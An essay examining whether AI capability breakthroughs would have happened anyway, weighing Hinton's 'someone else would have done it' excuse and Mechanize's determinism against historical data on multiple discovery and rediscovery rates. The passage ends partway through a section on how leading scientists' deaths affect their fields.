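# Would AI breakthroughs have happened anyway, and does that excuse the people who made them?

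## The excuse and what it assumes

People who help build a dangerous technology often answer their critics by saying that someone else would have built it anyway. In artificial intelligence, people use this argument most often to defend capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able, as distinct from safer. The best-known statement of it comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks (programs that learn from examples and loosely resemble the brain) underlies systems such as ChatGPT. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported the remark and Hinton's opinion that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

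The excuse is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if a given person, team or event had been absent. It is also a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Hinton himself called it an excuse, which suggests that he did not consider it a full justification, and he offered a second defence from the start.

### What Hinton has said since

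In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) describes meeting Hinton ten minutes after the Times announced his departure and asking whether he regretted his life's work. Hinton said he had no real regrets and mentioned "the standard excuse". He added that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked large and certain while the risks had looked distant and doubtful, so working on it "was a wise decision at the time". This second reason concerns what Hinton knew, not what other people would have done.

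Hinton added to this in December 2024, at a press conference in Stockholm a few days before he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports him saying he had no "guilty regret", the kind people feel when they knew at the time that they should not be doing what they did. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier. In that account, he did not argue that someone else would have done the work anyway.

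A year later, Hinton used both defences in one answer. When Zhao (2025) asked him about regret in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he again distinguished guilty regret from regret in hindsight. He felt a little regret in hindsight, because AI is arriving faster than he expected and people may not have time to work out how to live with it, but he said he would make the same choice again with the same knowledge. He added that physics would have been delayed a long time without Newton or Einstein, whereas without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", so he does not "feel that guilty".

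The two defences are independent. If AI would have come thirty years later without Hinton, he could still say that he had expected it to do good and had no reason to think otherwise. If he had foreseen every danger in 1986, his only defence would be that someone else would have done the same work without him.

The defence from knowledge is open to the objection that Hinton ought to have known about the danger. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, given during Nobel week, he recalls that Alan Turing had already implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. Hinton had thought the danger was remote and left it for later. He can be criticised somewhat for that, but few researchers in the 1980s had reason to think such machines were near.

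People who build AI now can mostly no longer say they didn't know the risks. The labs building the most capable systems employ people who have heard the warnings, many of them from Hinton. They can still argue that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that someone else would do the work. Hinton also made the first argument in 2023. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* reports that he told *60 Minutes* he had no regrets because of AI's enormous potential benefits. But because people building AI now can't plead ignorance, they have to rely on the second argument more than he ever did.

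### The argument from inevitability

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the fullest current case for the excuse. The three wrote it on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate the whole economy. They defend a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order and at roughly fixed times, whatever people choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

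Barnett and colleagues begin with the claim that technologies appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. (Finding out how common such multiple discoveries are would take more data than a handful of famous cases.) Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero and bureaucracies that collected taxes. Their only example from AI is GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's level first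 existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also claim that attempts to stop a valuable technology fail. The obvious objection is that the United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations. They reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption; all three efforts failed. Human cloning is the hardest case for the argument because the ban on it has held. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible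 for only about one human generation.

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI is like the weapons rather than the power stations. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without people. They argue that machines that replace workers will therefore outcompete machines that assist them, and that any country that holds back will fall behind. They conclude that the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. In the essay, which ends with an invitation to apply for a job, they favour hastening it for the sake of material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

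Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The printing press, the British machines and the encryption software all existed before any government tried to restrict them. Their history shows that an invention is hard to contain once it exists, but not that a second inventor was close behind the first, which is what the excuse requires.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He grants that inventions depend on earlier inventions but denies that the order is fixed. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and built long paved roads, yet never used a cart. Drago also complains that Barnett and colleagues change their claim halfway through, from one about technologies in general to one about technologies that confer a quick and overwhelming advantage. They can then say, after the fact, that anything people could have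 built but didn't conferred no such advantage, so no example could ever refute the theory. This seems a fair complaint about their treatment of cloning, but it is less fair to their argument about AI, where they say beforehand what the advantage is supposed to be.

Drago's own counterexample is the AI industry. Google chose to publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Donors who expected no return paid to set up OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general machine intelligence decades closer. These were clearly choices, but he doesn't estimate how soon another company would have made similar ones, so "decades" is a guess.

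Hinton and Mechanize also use inevitability in conflicting ways. Hinton feels little guilt because his work brought AI forward by only a week or two. Barnett and colleagues want engineers to join them because the work will bring cures soon enough to save lives that would otherwise be lost. An engineer who takes the job for that reason cannot also use Hinton's excuse. If one more engineer brings the benefits forward, the same engineer brings forward whatever harms come with them, and leaves less time to prepare.

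### Four claims in one sentence

"If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" sounds like a single statement. As an excuse it contains four:

1. Someone else would have done it.
2. They would have done it at about the same time.
3. They would have done it in about the same way.
4. If all that is so, the person who did it did nothing wrong.

The first claim is the easiest to accept because it sets no deadline. Drago mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe people lost for nearly two thousand years and only recently worked out again. Somebody else did eventually rediscover it, but builders in the centuries between had to do without it.

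So the excuse needs a separate claim about the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a discovery would have come without the people who made it. Hinton puts the delay for his own work at a week or two, but that was an impression he gave in conversation, and he offered no calculation. Barnett and colleagues do not commit to a figure, and they concede that bans and regulation can slow a technology down. That concession matters more than they acknowledge, because Hinton's worry in hindsight is that AI is coming too fast for people to learn to control it. On that view, a delay of some years would have been very valuable even if the technology was certain to arrive.

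Two groups can build the same thing and handle it very differently. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had chatbots for quite a long time and held them back, which he thought was responsible, but that it could do so only while it led the field. Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, he said, Google had no choice but to release its own. If he is right, it mattered who led, even though the underlying technology was much the same. Drago similarly argues that nothing in the nature of computing forces people to develop tools for cyberattack before tools for defence. A person who says that a rival would have done the same work often assumes, without saying so, that the rival would have been equally careful.

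The last claim is a moral one, and no amount of evidence about inventors can establish it. A man who steals a bicycle is still a thief even if someone else was about to steal it. Philosophers have studied such cases as preemption, where a backup cause never gets to act, and overdetermination, where two causes operate at once and each is sufficient. They disagree about how these cases affect blame.

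Drago coined the word "technocalvinism" for the belief both that technology is beyond human control and that this leaves people blameless for what they do. The name refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago attributes the belief to Mechanize, but that is not quite what Barnett and colleagues wrote. They say that full automation will be good, in which case there is nothing to feel guilty about, but they never say that inevitability removes guilt. Hinton comes closer to the belief Drago attacks. He thinks AI may end in catastrophe, and he gives his own replaceability as a reason for not feeling very guilty about it.

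### Who "someone else" is

The excuse also means something different depending on how much of the field stops. If an employee turns down a job, the lab hires the next candidate on its list. If a whole team resigns, the lab needs another group with the same skills, which is harder to find. If a lab shuts, a rival needs comparable chips, money and staff to replace it. If a country stops, the work passes to labs abroad; Hinton told Lazarus that a pause in the West would achieve nothing because China would not pause. If the entire field stops, nobody in it is left to take over, so outsiders would have to want the same thing and start again.

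Evidence for one of these levels is not evidence for another. Drago reports that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars and, after he refused, raised the offer by about half. Drago takes this as a sign that very few people can push the frontier forward. The offer suggests that Meta did not expect the next candidate to do as well. But a company will also pay such sums to get ahead of its competitors, and the researcher would presumably have gone on doing similar work somewhere else. Someone can be very hard for Meta to replace but make much less difference to when the field as a whole makes an advance.

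Hinton's own career gives the clearest example. He told Zhao that twenty or forty years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on ideas like his. Without any one of them, the other ninety-nine might well have filled the gap, which is how he arrives at a week or two. Without all hundred, it is hard to see who would have taken up the subject, or when, because Hinton recalls in the University of Toronto's *In his words* that most people in AI were confident neural networks would never work. The claim that somebody else would have done it may therefore hold for Hinton but not, for a good many years at least, for the small community he belonged to.

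Hinton estimates that hundreds of thousands of clever people now work on AI, and he told Zhao that any one of them has only a small chance of finding the next major idea. If he is right, an ordinary researcher today has a better claim to the excuse than Hinton had when he made it famous.

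## How often discoveries are made more than once

Barnett and colleagues cite aluminium smelting and the telephone, each invented independently by two people. These examples come from a collection that scholars began over a century ago. Scholars call a discovery a multiple if two or more parties make it independently, and a singleton if only one does. In 1922 William Ogburn, an American sociologist, and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 multiples in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". Ogburn thought they were. According to *Social Change*, an early analysis of his theory, he reasoned that the culture of a period supplies the materials and concepts inventors work with, so even a genius only brings out what the age was about to produce.

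The sociologist Robert Merton made a bolder claim in 1961, with 264 cases of his own. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his proposal that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". Merton argued that many singletons would have been multiples if the first scientist hadn't published. Others working on the same problem read the paper and turn to something else, so the record shows only one discoverer. If Merton was right, nearly every scientist who made a discovery could truthfully say that somebody else would have made it. But his theory fits almost any record, because the published literature looks the same whether a discoverer had five rivals who gave up or no rivals at all.

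The psychologist Dean Simonton later gathered 1,434 multiples from the years 1350 to 1990, which Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, say took a decade of searching by hand. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that multiples can happen, not how often they do, because nobody who compiled one also counted the discoveries made only once. Simonton's 1,434 multiples would be nearly half of all discoveries if people made 3,000 in that period, but only about 0.05% if they made three million. The compilers also searched specifically for multiples, mostly among famous discoveries, whose history other people had already written.

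### From lists to rates

Asking scientists about their current projects can help estimate what share of all projects are anticipated by someone else. In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Clancy reports that 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2% said a rival had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. This is compatible with the career figure, because at that rate a scientist has a 63% chance of being beaten at least once in about forty projects. Hagstrom relied on respondents' own reports. Some may have counted a loosely similar paper as an anticipation, and others may not yet have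 noticed a paper that had anticipated their work.

Structural biology offers much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the upload secret until the paper appears, or for a year if none does. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to find cases where two teams had finished the same protein without knowing each other's results. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded its model of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden uploaded a nearly identical model a week later. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August.

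Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 structures from 1999 to 2017. Just under 5% of the structures were in a race, and the chance that a rival would scoop a finished project was 2.9%. (Clancy, who worked from an earlier draft, gives 2.9% as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer.) This is close to the figure from Hagstrom's survey, which is reassuring because the methods are so different. But many structures in the archive are follow-up work on proteins that somebody had already solved, and those teams were not racing to be first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2024), Hill and Stein kept only the first structure of each protein, and the share in races was higher, at roughly 6% to 10% depending on the protein.

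Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, tried to detect multiples by looking for technical words that entered the field through several papers in the same year. Clancy counts 3,488 new words between 2007 and 2011 that turned up again in at least one later year. Of these, 197, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. He thinks this share is too high because one author can use a new word in two papers. For example, six papers introduced "epigenome" in 2010, but four of them had authors in common, so Painter and colleagues merged those four into a single event.

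A shared word is also weak evidence of a shared discovery. Five papers introduced "triglyceride" to evolutionary medicine in 2009. One was about lung growth in rats and another about diet and metabolic disease in Samoa. The word was already familiar elsewhere in science, as were all the others that Painter and colleagues studied closely.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used citations instead. He reasoned that when later authors keep citing the same two papers side by side in one set of brackets, they regard the papers as sources for the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database that held about 29 million biomedical papers. Dividing the pairs by the papers gives a rate of about 0.04%. However, the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Clancy could not establish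 how many papers qualify, but if only one in a hundred does, the rate is nearly 4%. Hill and Stein add that the method misses races in which the winner took almost all the citations or the loser abandoned the project.

Patents have the lowest rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided who had invented it first in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of 0.02%, less than a hundredth of the rate in structural biology.

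The 0.02% figure is weak evidence, because a company that learns of a rival's invention may never file an application of its own, and then no interference can arise. Cotropia and Schwartz, whose work Clancy also describes, studied 1.4 million patents issued by the same patent office between 1999 and 2007. They found that examiners had later cited about 14% of them as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. But many of those later applicants had only written their claims too broadly, and some may have been copying. So the 14% figure is no more reliable than the 0.02% figure, and the true rate of independent invention could lie almost anywhere between them.

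Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) made a newer attempt in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. They used the citation network to give every paper two sets of coordinates. The "past vector" depends on the work the paper builds on, and the "future vector" depends on the later work that builds on the paper. If two papers report the same discovery, later scientists should use them in much the same way, so their future vectors should nearly coincide. In physics, this method found 18,417 candidate pairs.

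Kim and colleagues then examined 80 highly cited papers from among the candidates. They judged that 64 belonged to a simultaneous discovery, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had published the work twice. That left 34 papers whose discovery someone else had also made independently. The method, which they published in *Science Advances* in 2026, is therefore a good way to find multiples that historians have overlooked. But it doesn't give an overall rate, and a rate calculated from the raw pairs would be much too high.

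### Missing rivals and false twins

Merton was right that counts of this kind leave out many losers. Hill and Stein counted a team as scooped only if it had already uploaded a finished structure when the winner's came out. They also looked for teams that had collected their X-ray data by then but were still working on the model. Among the cases with usable dates, 1,778 teams lost at this earlier stage, compared with 979 at the later one, so including them nearly triples the count. The early losers took 1.4 years longer to finish than the late ones, often added further proteins to the paper, and could use the winner's structure as a guide. Even the larger count omits teams that gave up when they saw the winning paper, because they left no trace in the archive.

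Some of the closest races are missing too. Hill and Stein wanted to measure how much a scientist loses by coming second, so they dropped pairs that finished less than two weeks apart and pairs that a journal had published together in one issue. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the clearest multiples.

Counts of simultaneous discovery also leave out repeats made decades apart by people who had never heard of the earlier work. *Re-inventing Willis* lists several from mathematics. Bienaymé and Cournot worked out the theory of branching processes, which describes how family names spread or die out, in the 1840s. Galton and Watson found it again in the 1870s, Fisher in 1922, and several others by the end of the 1940s, including people working on polymers and on nuclear chain reactions.

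Even tripling the 2.9% to allow for these omissions gives a risk of less than 9% per project. Merton's claim that most singletons are multiples cut short by publication would hold only if far more teams quit before they had any data to show. That is possible in structural biology, where growing a usable crystal can be the slowest part of the work and nobody records failed attempts, but it is a guess because those teams would have left no evidence.

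The opposite error is to count discoveries as a multiple when they were not independent, or not the same discovery. Li and colleagues count the structure of DNA as a multiple because Franklin and Gosling published evidence for a double helix in 1953, three pages from Watson and Crick's paper in the same issue of *Nature*. But before Watson and Crick built their model, Watson had seen an X-ray photograph that Gosling took in Franklin's laboratory. Franklin might well have found the structure on her own, but it is much less clear that Watson and Crick would have found it without her. Counting the case as two independent discoveries hides this difference.

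Energy conservation is a standard example of multiple discovery, since at least four scientists announced some version of it in the 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied their statements and found that they had said different things. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* cites his view that this was not really a simultaneous discovery. The separate pieces looked like one idea only later, when physicists knew the general law.

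The same problem affects the boldest recent claim for Merton's side. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 heavily cited papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper but not the one it built on. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, they counted these as multiple discoveries, and they concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. They compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles, but gas lamps also replaced candles, and they are a different invention from light bulbs. Two papers can make an older one obsolete in different ways, so this method shows only that important problems attract several solutions. The excuse works only if a rival would have found the same solution, or at least one with the same consequences.

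### The arithmetic of chance

A simple probability model connects the number of people who try for a discovery with the number who make it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price introduced it in 1963 by imagining a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples. Each man grabs one apple at random, so some apples end up in one hand, some in two or more, and some stay on the tree. Simonton developed the same idea with larger lists.

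When many people each have a small and independent chance of success, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If the mean number of independent successes per possible discovery is m, then the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

In Price's orchard, m is 1. The formula then gives about 368 apples that nobody picks, 368 that one man picks, and 264 that two or more men pick. People hear only about the 632 apples that somebody picked. Of those, 58% are singletons and 42% are multiples.

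Price thought this agreed well with Merton's list, because the numbers of double, triple and quadruple discoveries fell off at about the right rate. But Merton had listed no singletons, and nobody can list discoveries that no one has made, so Price had to infer both numbers from the counts of multiple discoveries. The 42% is therefore an estimate from the model, and nobody has counted it. It is also fragile, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same spread of doubles and triples but imply different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

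The model can also be used to estimate the mean, m, from the share of discoveries that are multiples. That share is 1 − m/(e^m − 1), or about m/2 when m is small. Hill and Stein's 2.9%, which comes from the best modern data, therefore implies a mean of about 0.06, roughly one-seventeenth of the mean of 1 suggested by the famous lists. The 2.9% is strictly the chance that a project loses its race, but this nearly equals the share of multiples when rivals are so scarce.

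| Mean successes per possible discovery | Possible discoveries that nobody makes | Discoveries made more than once | Discoverers with at least one rival who also succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 95% |

The last column shows the percentage of discoverers for whom the excuse "somebody else would have done it" would be true. These percentages are higher than the shares of multiples because every multiple has at least two discoverers. With a mean of 1, the excuse would be true for 63% of discoverers, even though most discoveries would be singletons. With a mean of 0.06, it would be true for about 6%.

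These figures depend on strong assumptions. The model treats every attempt as independent, so no one gets a hint from a rival or hears that a problem can be solved. It also assumes that every attempt is completed, whereas Merton argued that publication makes people stop. And it covers only the period before news of the discovery gets out. A discovery that no one else made in that period might still have been made a year or fifty years later, and estimating that delay requires a separate calculation.

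The least realistic assumption is that every discovery has the same mean. Li and colleagues tested the Poisson curve on Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 from their own citation data, and it fitted none of them. All four collections had a long tail, with more discoveries made by many people at once than the model predicts. They regard this as a fault in Merton's mathematics that does not undermine his main claim. But a long tail would also be expected if a few problems attract many researchers while most attract hardly any. In that case, little can be inferred about any particular discovery from an average rate, whether high or low.

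### Ideas that everyone can see are important

Scientists prefer to work on problems that look important, and this affects how many rivals they have. The effect is hard to measure because a race may itself draw attention that increases a paper's citations. Hill and Stein avoided this problem by predicting each protein's citations from its type, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of papers that had already discussed it, all of which anyone could have known before starting. The predictions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how highly papers ranked, but they were good enough to sort proteins into more and less promising ones.

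The most promising proteins were in races more than 10% of the time, and the least promising less than 6%. Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 3.8 percentage points, or about 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. They explain this with a model in which two scientists each decide how much to invest in starting a project. Both invest more in a more promising project, so it is more likely that both will start it and end up racing, which makes them hurry. The promising structures were finished over two months sooner than the others, and their quality was clearly worse.

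Other evidence also suggests that important discoveries are more likely to be made more than once. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group, though that total includes work that came after the first solution. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to report that someone had beaten them to a discovery, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to cite a patent against a later application if other patents cited it often, if its owner kept paying the renewal fees, or if it ended up in court. The patent result is weaker support, since people also have more reason to copy a valuable invention.

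Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology has plenty of backup and that the branches and twigs have little. Discoveries have little backup when nobody sees their importance until afterwards, because few people are looking for them and it may be a long time before anyone tries again. Clancy seems right about the direction of the effect, but the evidence for its size is thinner. His claim about the trunk assumes that someone with an important idea faces a 10% risk each year that a rival will publish first, a number he offers as an illustration. In the protein data, a race rate of 10% corresponds to a mean of about 0.2, so fewer than one discoverer in five had a rival who also finished. The true share who had rivals must be higher, because this figure leaves out those who dropped out early, but nobody knows by how much.

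Scientists seem to overestimate how often rivals scoop them. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project and to guess the chance that a rival would publish first. The average guess was 27%, but the chance was 8% in the most comparable real cases, where one of the racing teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Only about 9% of the people they contacted replied, and some may have had a looser kind of overlap in mind than Hill and Stein measured. Still, if specialists overestimate this risk about threefold, Hinton's estimate that the world would have waited a week or two without him deserves some caution.

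Work attracts more competitors when its importance is easy to see. This helps explain why the excuse that someone else would have made the breakthrough suits AI engineers today better than it suited Hinton. Most of his field had written off the idea he worked on, and such ideas attract few rivals, whereas companies and governments can now see that more capable AI is valuable.

Rivals with the same goal may use different methods. A structural biologist knows which protein structure needs solving, and nine times out of ten the method is X-ray crystallography, so two teams working on the same protein will do nearly the same work. But AI researchers who all want a more capable system may have very different ideas about how to build one. Competition makes it likely that someone else would have taken the obvious next step, such as training a larger version of a model that already works. It is much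 weaker evidence that someone else was about to try an idea that most of the field thought was wrong.

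## How long a missed discovery would have waited

Nobody can disprove the claim that somebody else would eventually have made a discovery, because someone could always make it later. The claim is useful as an excuse only if it includes a date. An inventor who held back would have delayed things by a month if the nearest rival was a month behind, but a thirty-year gap would have given people a generation to prepare, or deprived them of a generation of benefits.

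### From a yearly chance to a wait

The rediscovery rate is the chance per month or year that someone else makes a discovery that nobody has made yet. Clancy estimates it from the risk that a rival scoops a project, which he puts at 2% to 3%. He imagines a scientist who has an idea that would take a year to work out, and who drops it. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2% a year, there is a 98% chance that nobody has done so after one year, and 98% of 98%, or about 96%, after two. With a rate of r per year, the chance that the discovery is still missing after t years is

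S(t) = (1 − r)^t

If a scientist abandons an ordinary idea, it will probably still be unpublished 20 years later. The chance is 67% at a rate of 2% and 54% at a rate of 3%. Clancy thinks even this is optimistic, because many projects take longer than a year. If the same 2% to 3% risk covers a two-year project, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%.

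If a missed discovery has the same chance r of being made each year, the average wait is 1/r, or 50 years when r is 2%. The median wait, by which time there is an even chance that someone has made the discovery, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r), or about 34 years at the same rate. The median is shorter because a few very long waits pull the average up.

| Rediscovery rate | Still missing after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | Median wait | Average wait |
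|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 98% | 90% | 67% | 34 years | 50 years |
| 3% a year | 97% | 86% | 54% | 23 years | 33 years |
| 10% a year | 90% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 10% a month | 28% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 6.6 months | 10 months |

The last row describes a crowded field. Thirty teams, each with a one in three hundred chance of making the discovery in a given month, would together have a chance close to 10% a month. At 10% a month, the chance over a year is 72%, half of all missed discoveries would be made within about 6.6 months, and only 8% would still be missing after two years. Nobody has measured a rate this high in any field, but anyone who says a rival was only months away is assuming a rate about this high.

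Hinton's figure of a week or two requires far more. For the average wait to be two weeks, somebody else must have a 50% chance of making the discovery each week. Perhaps he meant that the field would have lost a week or two, since researchers who lack one idea can sometimes reach the same goal by another route. That is easier to believe, but it means nobody else would have made his discovery, and the excuse depends on how good the other route was.

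### When the rate changes

These calculations assume a constant rate. Clancy points out that it might rise as scientists fill in the knowledge around the gap, or fall as they move on to other questions.

Either kind of change has a large effect. If the rate starts at 2% a year and rises by one percentage point every year, perhaps because the necessary equipment keeps getting cheaper, the median wait falls from 34 years to just over ten. If the rate instead starts at 10% and falls by a fifth every year as researchers lose interest, there is about a 60% chance that nobody ever makes the discovery, so there is no meaningful average wait.

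An average rate also hides differences between discoveries. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of being made each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average is about 5%, which would leave 36% still missing after 20 years. In fact 55% would be missing, because people would have made most of the easy discoveries but almost none of the hard ones. The longer a discovery has been missing, the more likely it is to be hard.

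Records of reinvention over longer periods would be better evidence than this arithmetic, but they are scarce because people who might have repeated a discovery usually hear about it first. Patent records come closest. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners cited 14% of patents against later applications over about a decade, but some of those applicants only had to narrow a claim. To allow for this, Clancy uses Frakes and Wasserman's data on 1.4 million other applications. Examiners rejected 56% of them at some point for lack of novelty, and 32% never became patents. Even if all the failures were due to lack of novelty, only 57% of the applications rejected on that ground would have failed. Applying that share to the 14% suggests that someone reinvented at most about 8% of patented inventions within a decade, or 0.8% a year.

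Clancy doesn't put much weight on this number, which still leaves out inventors who gave up and includes some who copied. He also describes a study by Lück and colleagues of the office's move to publishing applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Clashes between later applications and pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. So some inventors had been repeating work because it was secret, but most of the clashes had another cause.

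### Two scientific worlds

Wars and closed borders have sometimes kept scientists from learning of each other's discoveries for years. If someone else is usually close to making the same discovery, two separated communities should keep finding the same things. The First World War is one test of this. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) draws on papers from 160 leading journals, censuses of the world's university scientists, and date stamps in Harvard's library. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication, and in 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

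Citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to work from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, so Iaria and colleagues conclude that the drop was mostly due to scientists not knowing about the newer papers, rather than to spite. To find out whether the two sides were still working on the same things, Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using a program that recognises related words. The similarity between titles from opposite camps fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to titles from the same country, and it did not return to its prewar level until 1930. Leaving out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, hardly changed the result.

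The separation also reduced scientists' output. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the best work from the other camp also produced less Nobel-nominated research. If Americans had been producing results close to the German ones, the loss should have been smaller.

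This is fairly good but indirect evidence against quick rediscovery. Comparing titles can't prove whether two papers made the same discovery. The two sides were also separated too briefly and too incompletely to show what each would eventually have found.

The Cold War lasted much longer. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Soviet officials opened letters from abroad and required special permission to publish there. In 1936 the authorities attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin for saving his best results for foreign journals, and after that his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian. By the late 1980s the two countries specialised in very different subjects. Americans wrote about three times as many mathematical papers overall, but for every American paper in the same field, Soviet mathematicians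 wrote 1.4 on integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

Much of this difference goes back to a few people. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did far less than their numbers would suggest in the areas those two developed. John Milnor and Raoul Bott had a similar influence on the topology of manifolds in the United States, and Borjas and Doran say that Soviet mathematicians never replicated that work. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been unable to solve a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the border opened, he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even papers from before the collapse gained about 40% relative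 to their earlier trend, although many had been available in translation for years.

A few of these gaps had nothing to do with a lack of ideas. Soviet mathematicians lacked computers, and one American who knew some of them thought they avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was politically dangerous. Some discoveries were also made twice. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a new radiation belt around the earth, but Soviet rockets had detected it in 1959, and Soviet journals had already reported it in English translation. Both countries were sending instruments into space, and anyone who did so was likely to find the belt.

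Borjas and Doran also found no sign that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians greatly increased the total output of mathematics in America. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have reached the West anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. He proposes taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had a Western equivalent. That would test the excuse much better than differences in specialisation, which mostly concern ordinary papers.

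### When leading scientists die or lose their posts

A scientist's death removes one person and leaves the rest of the field in place, so it is the closest thing to an experiment on how easily that person can be replaced. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied 112 eminent academics who died suddenly. After the deaths, the academics' collaborators published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline was lasting. This shows that a leading scientist is hard for close colleagues to replace, but it doesn't show whether other people took up the work.

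In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used a program that groups papers by topic to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had fully made up for the decline.

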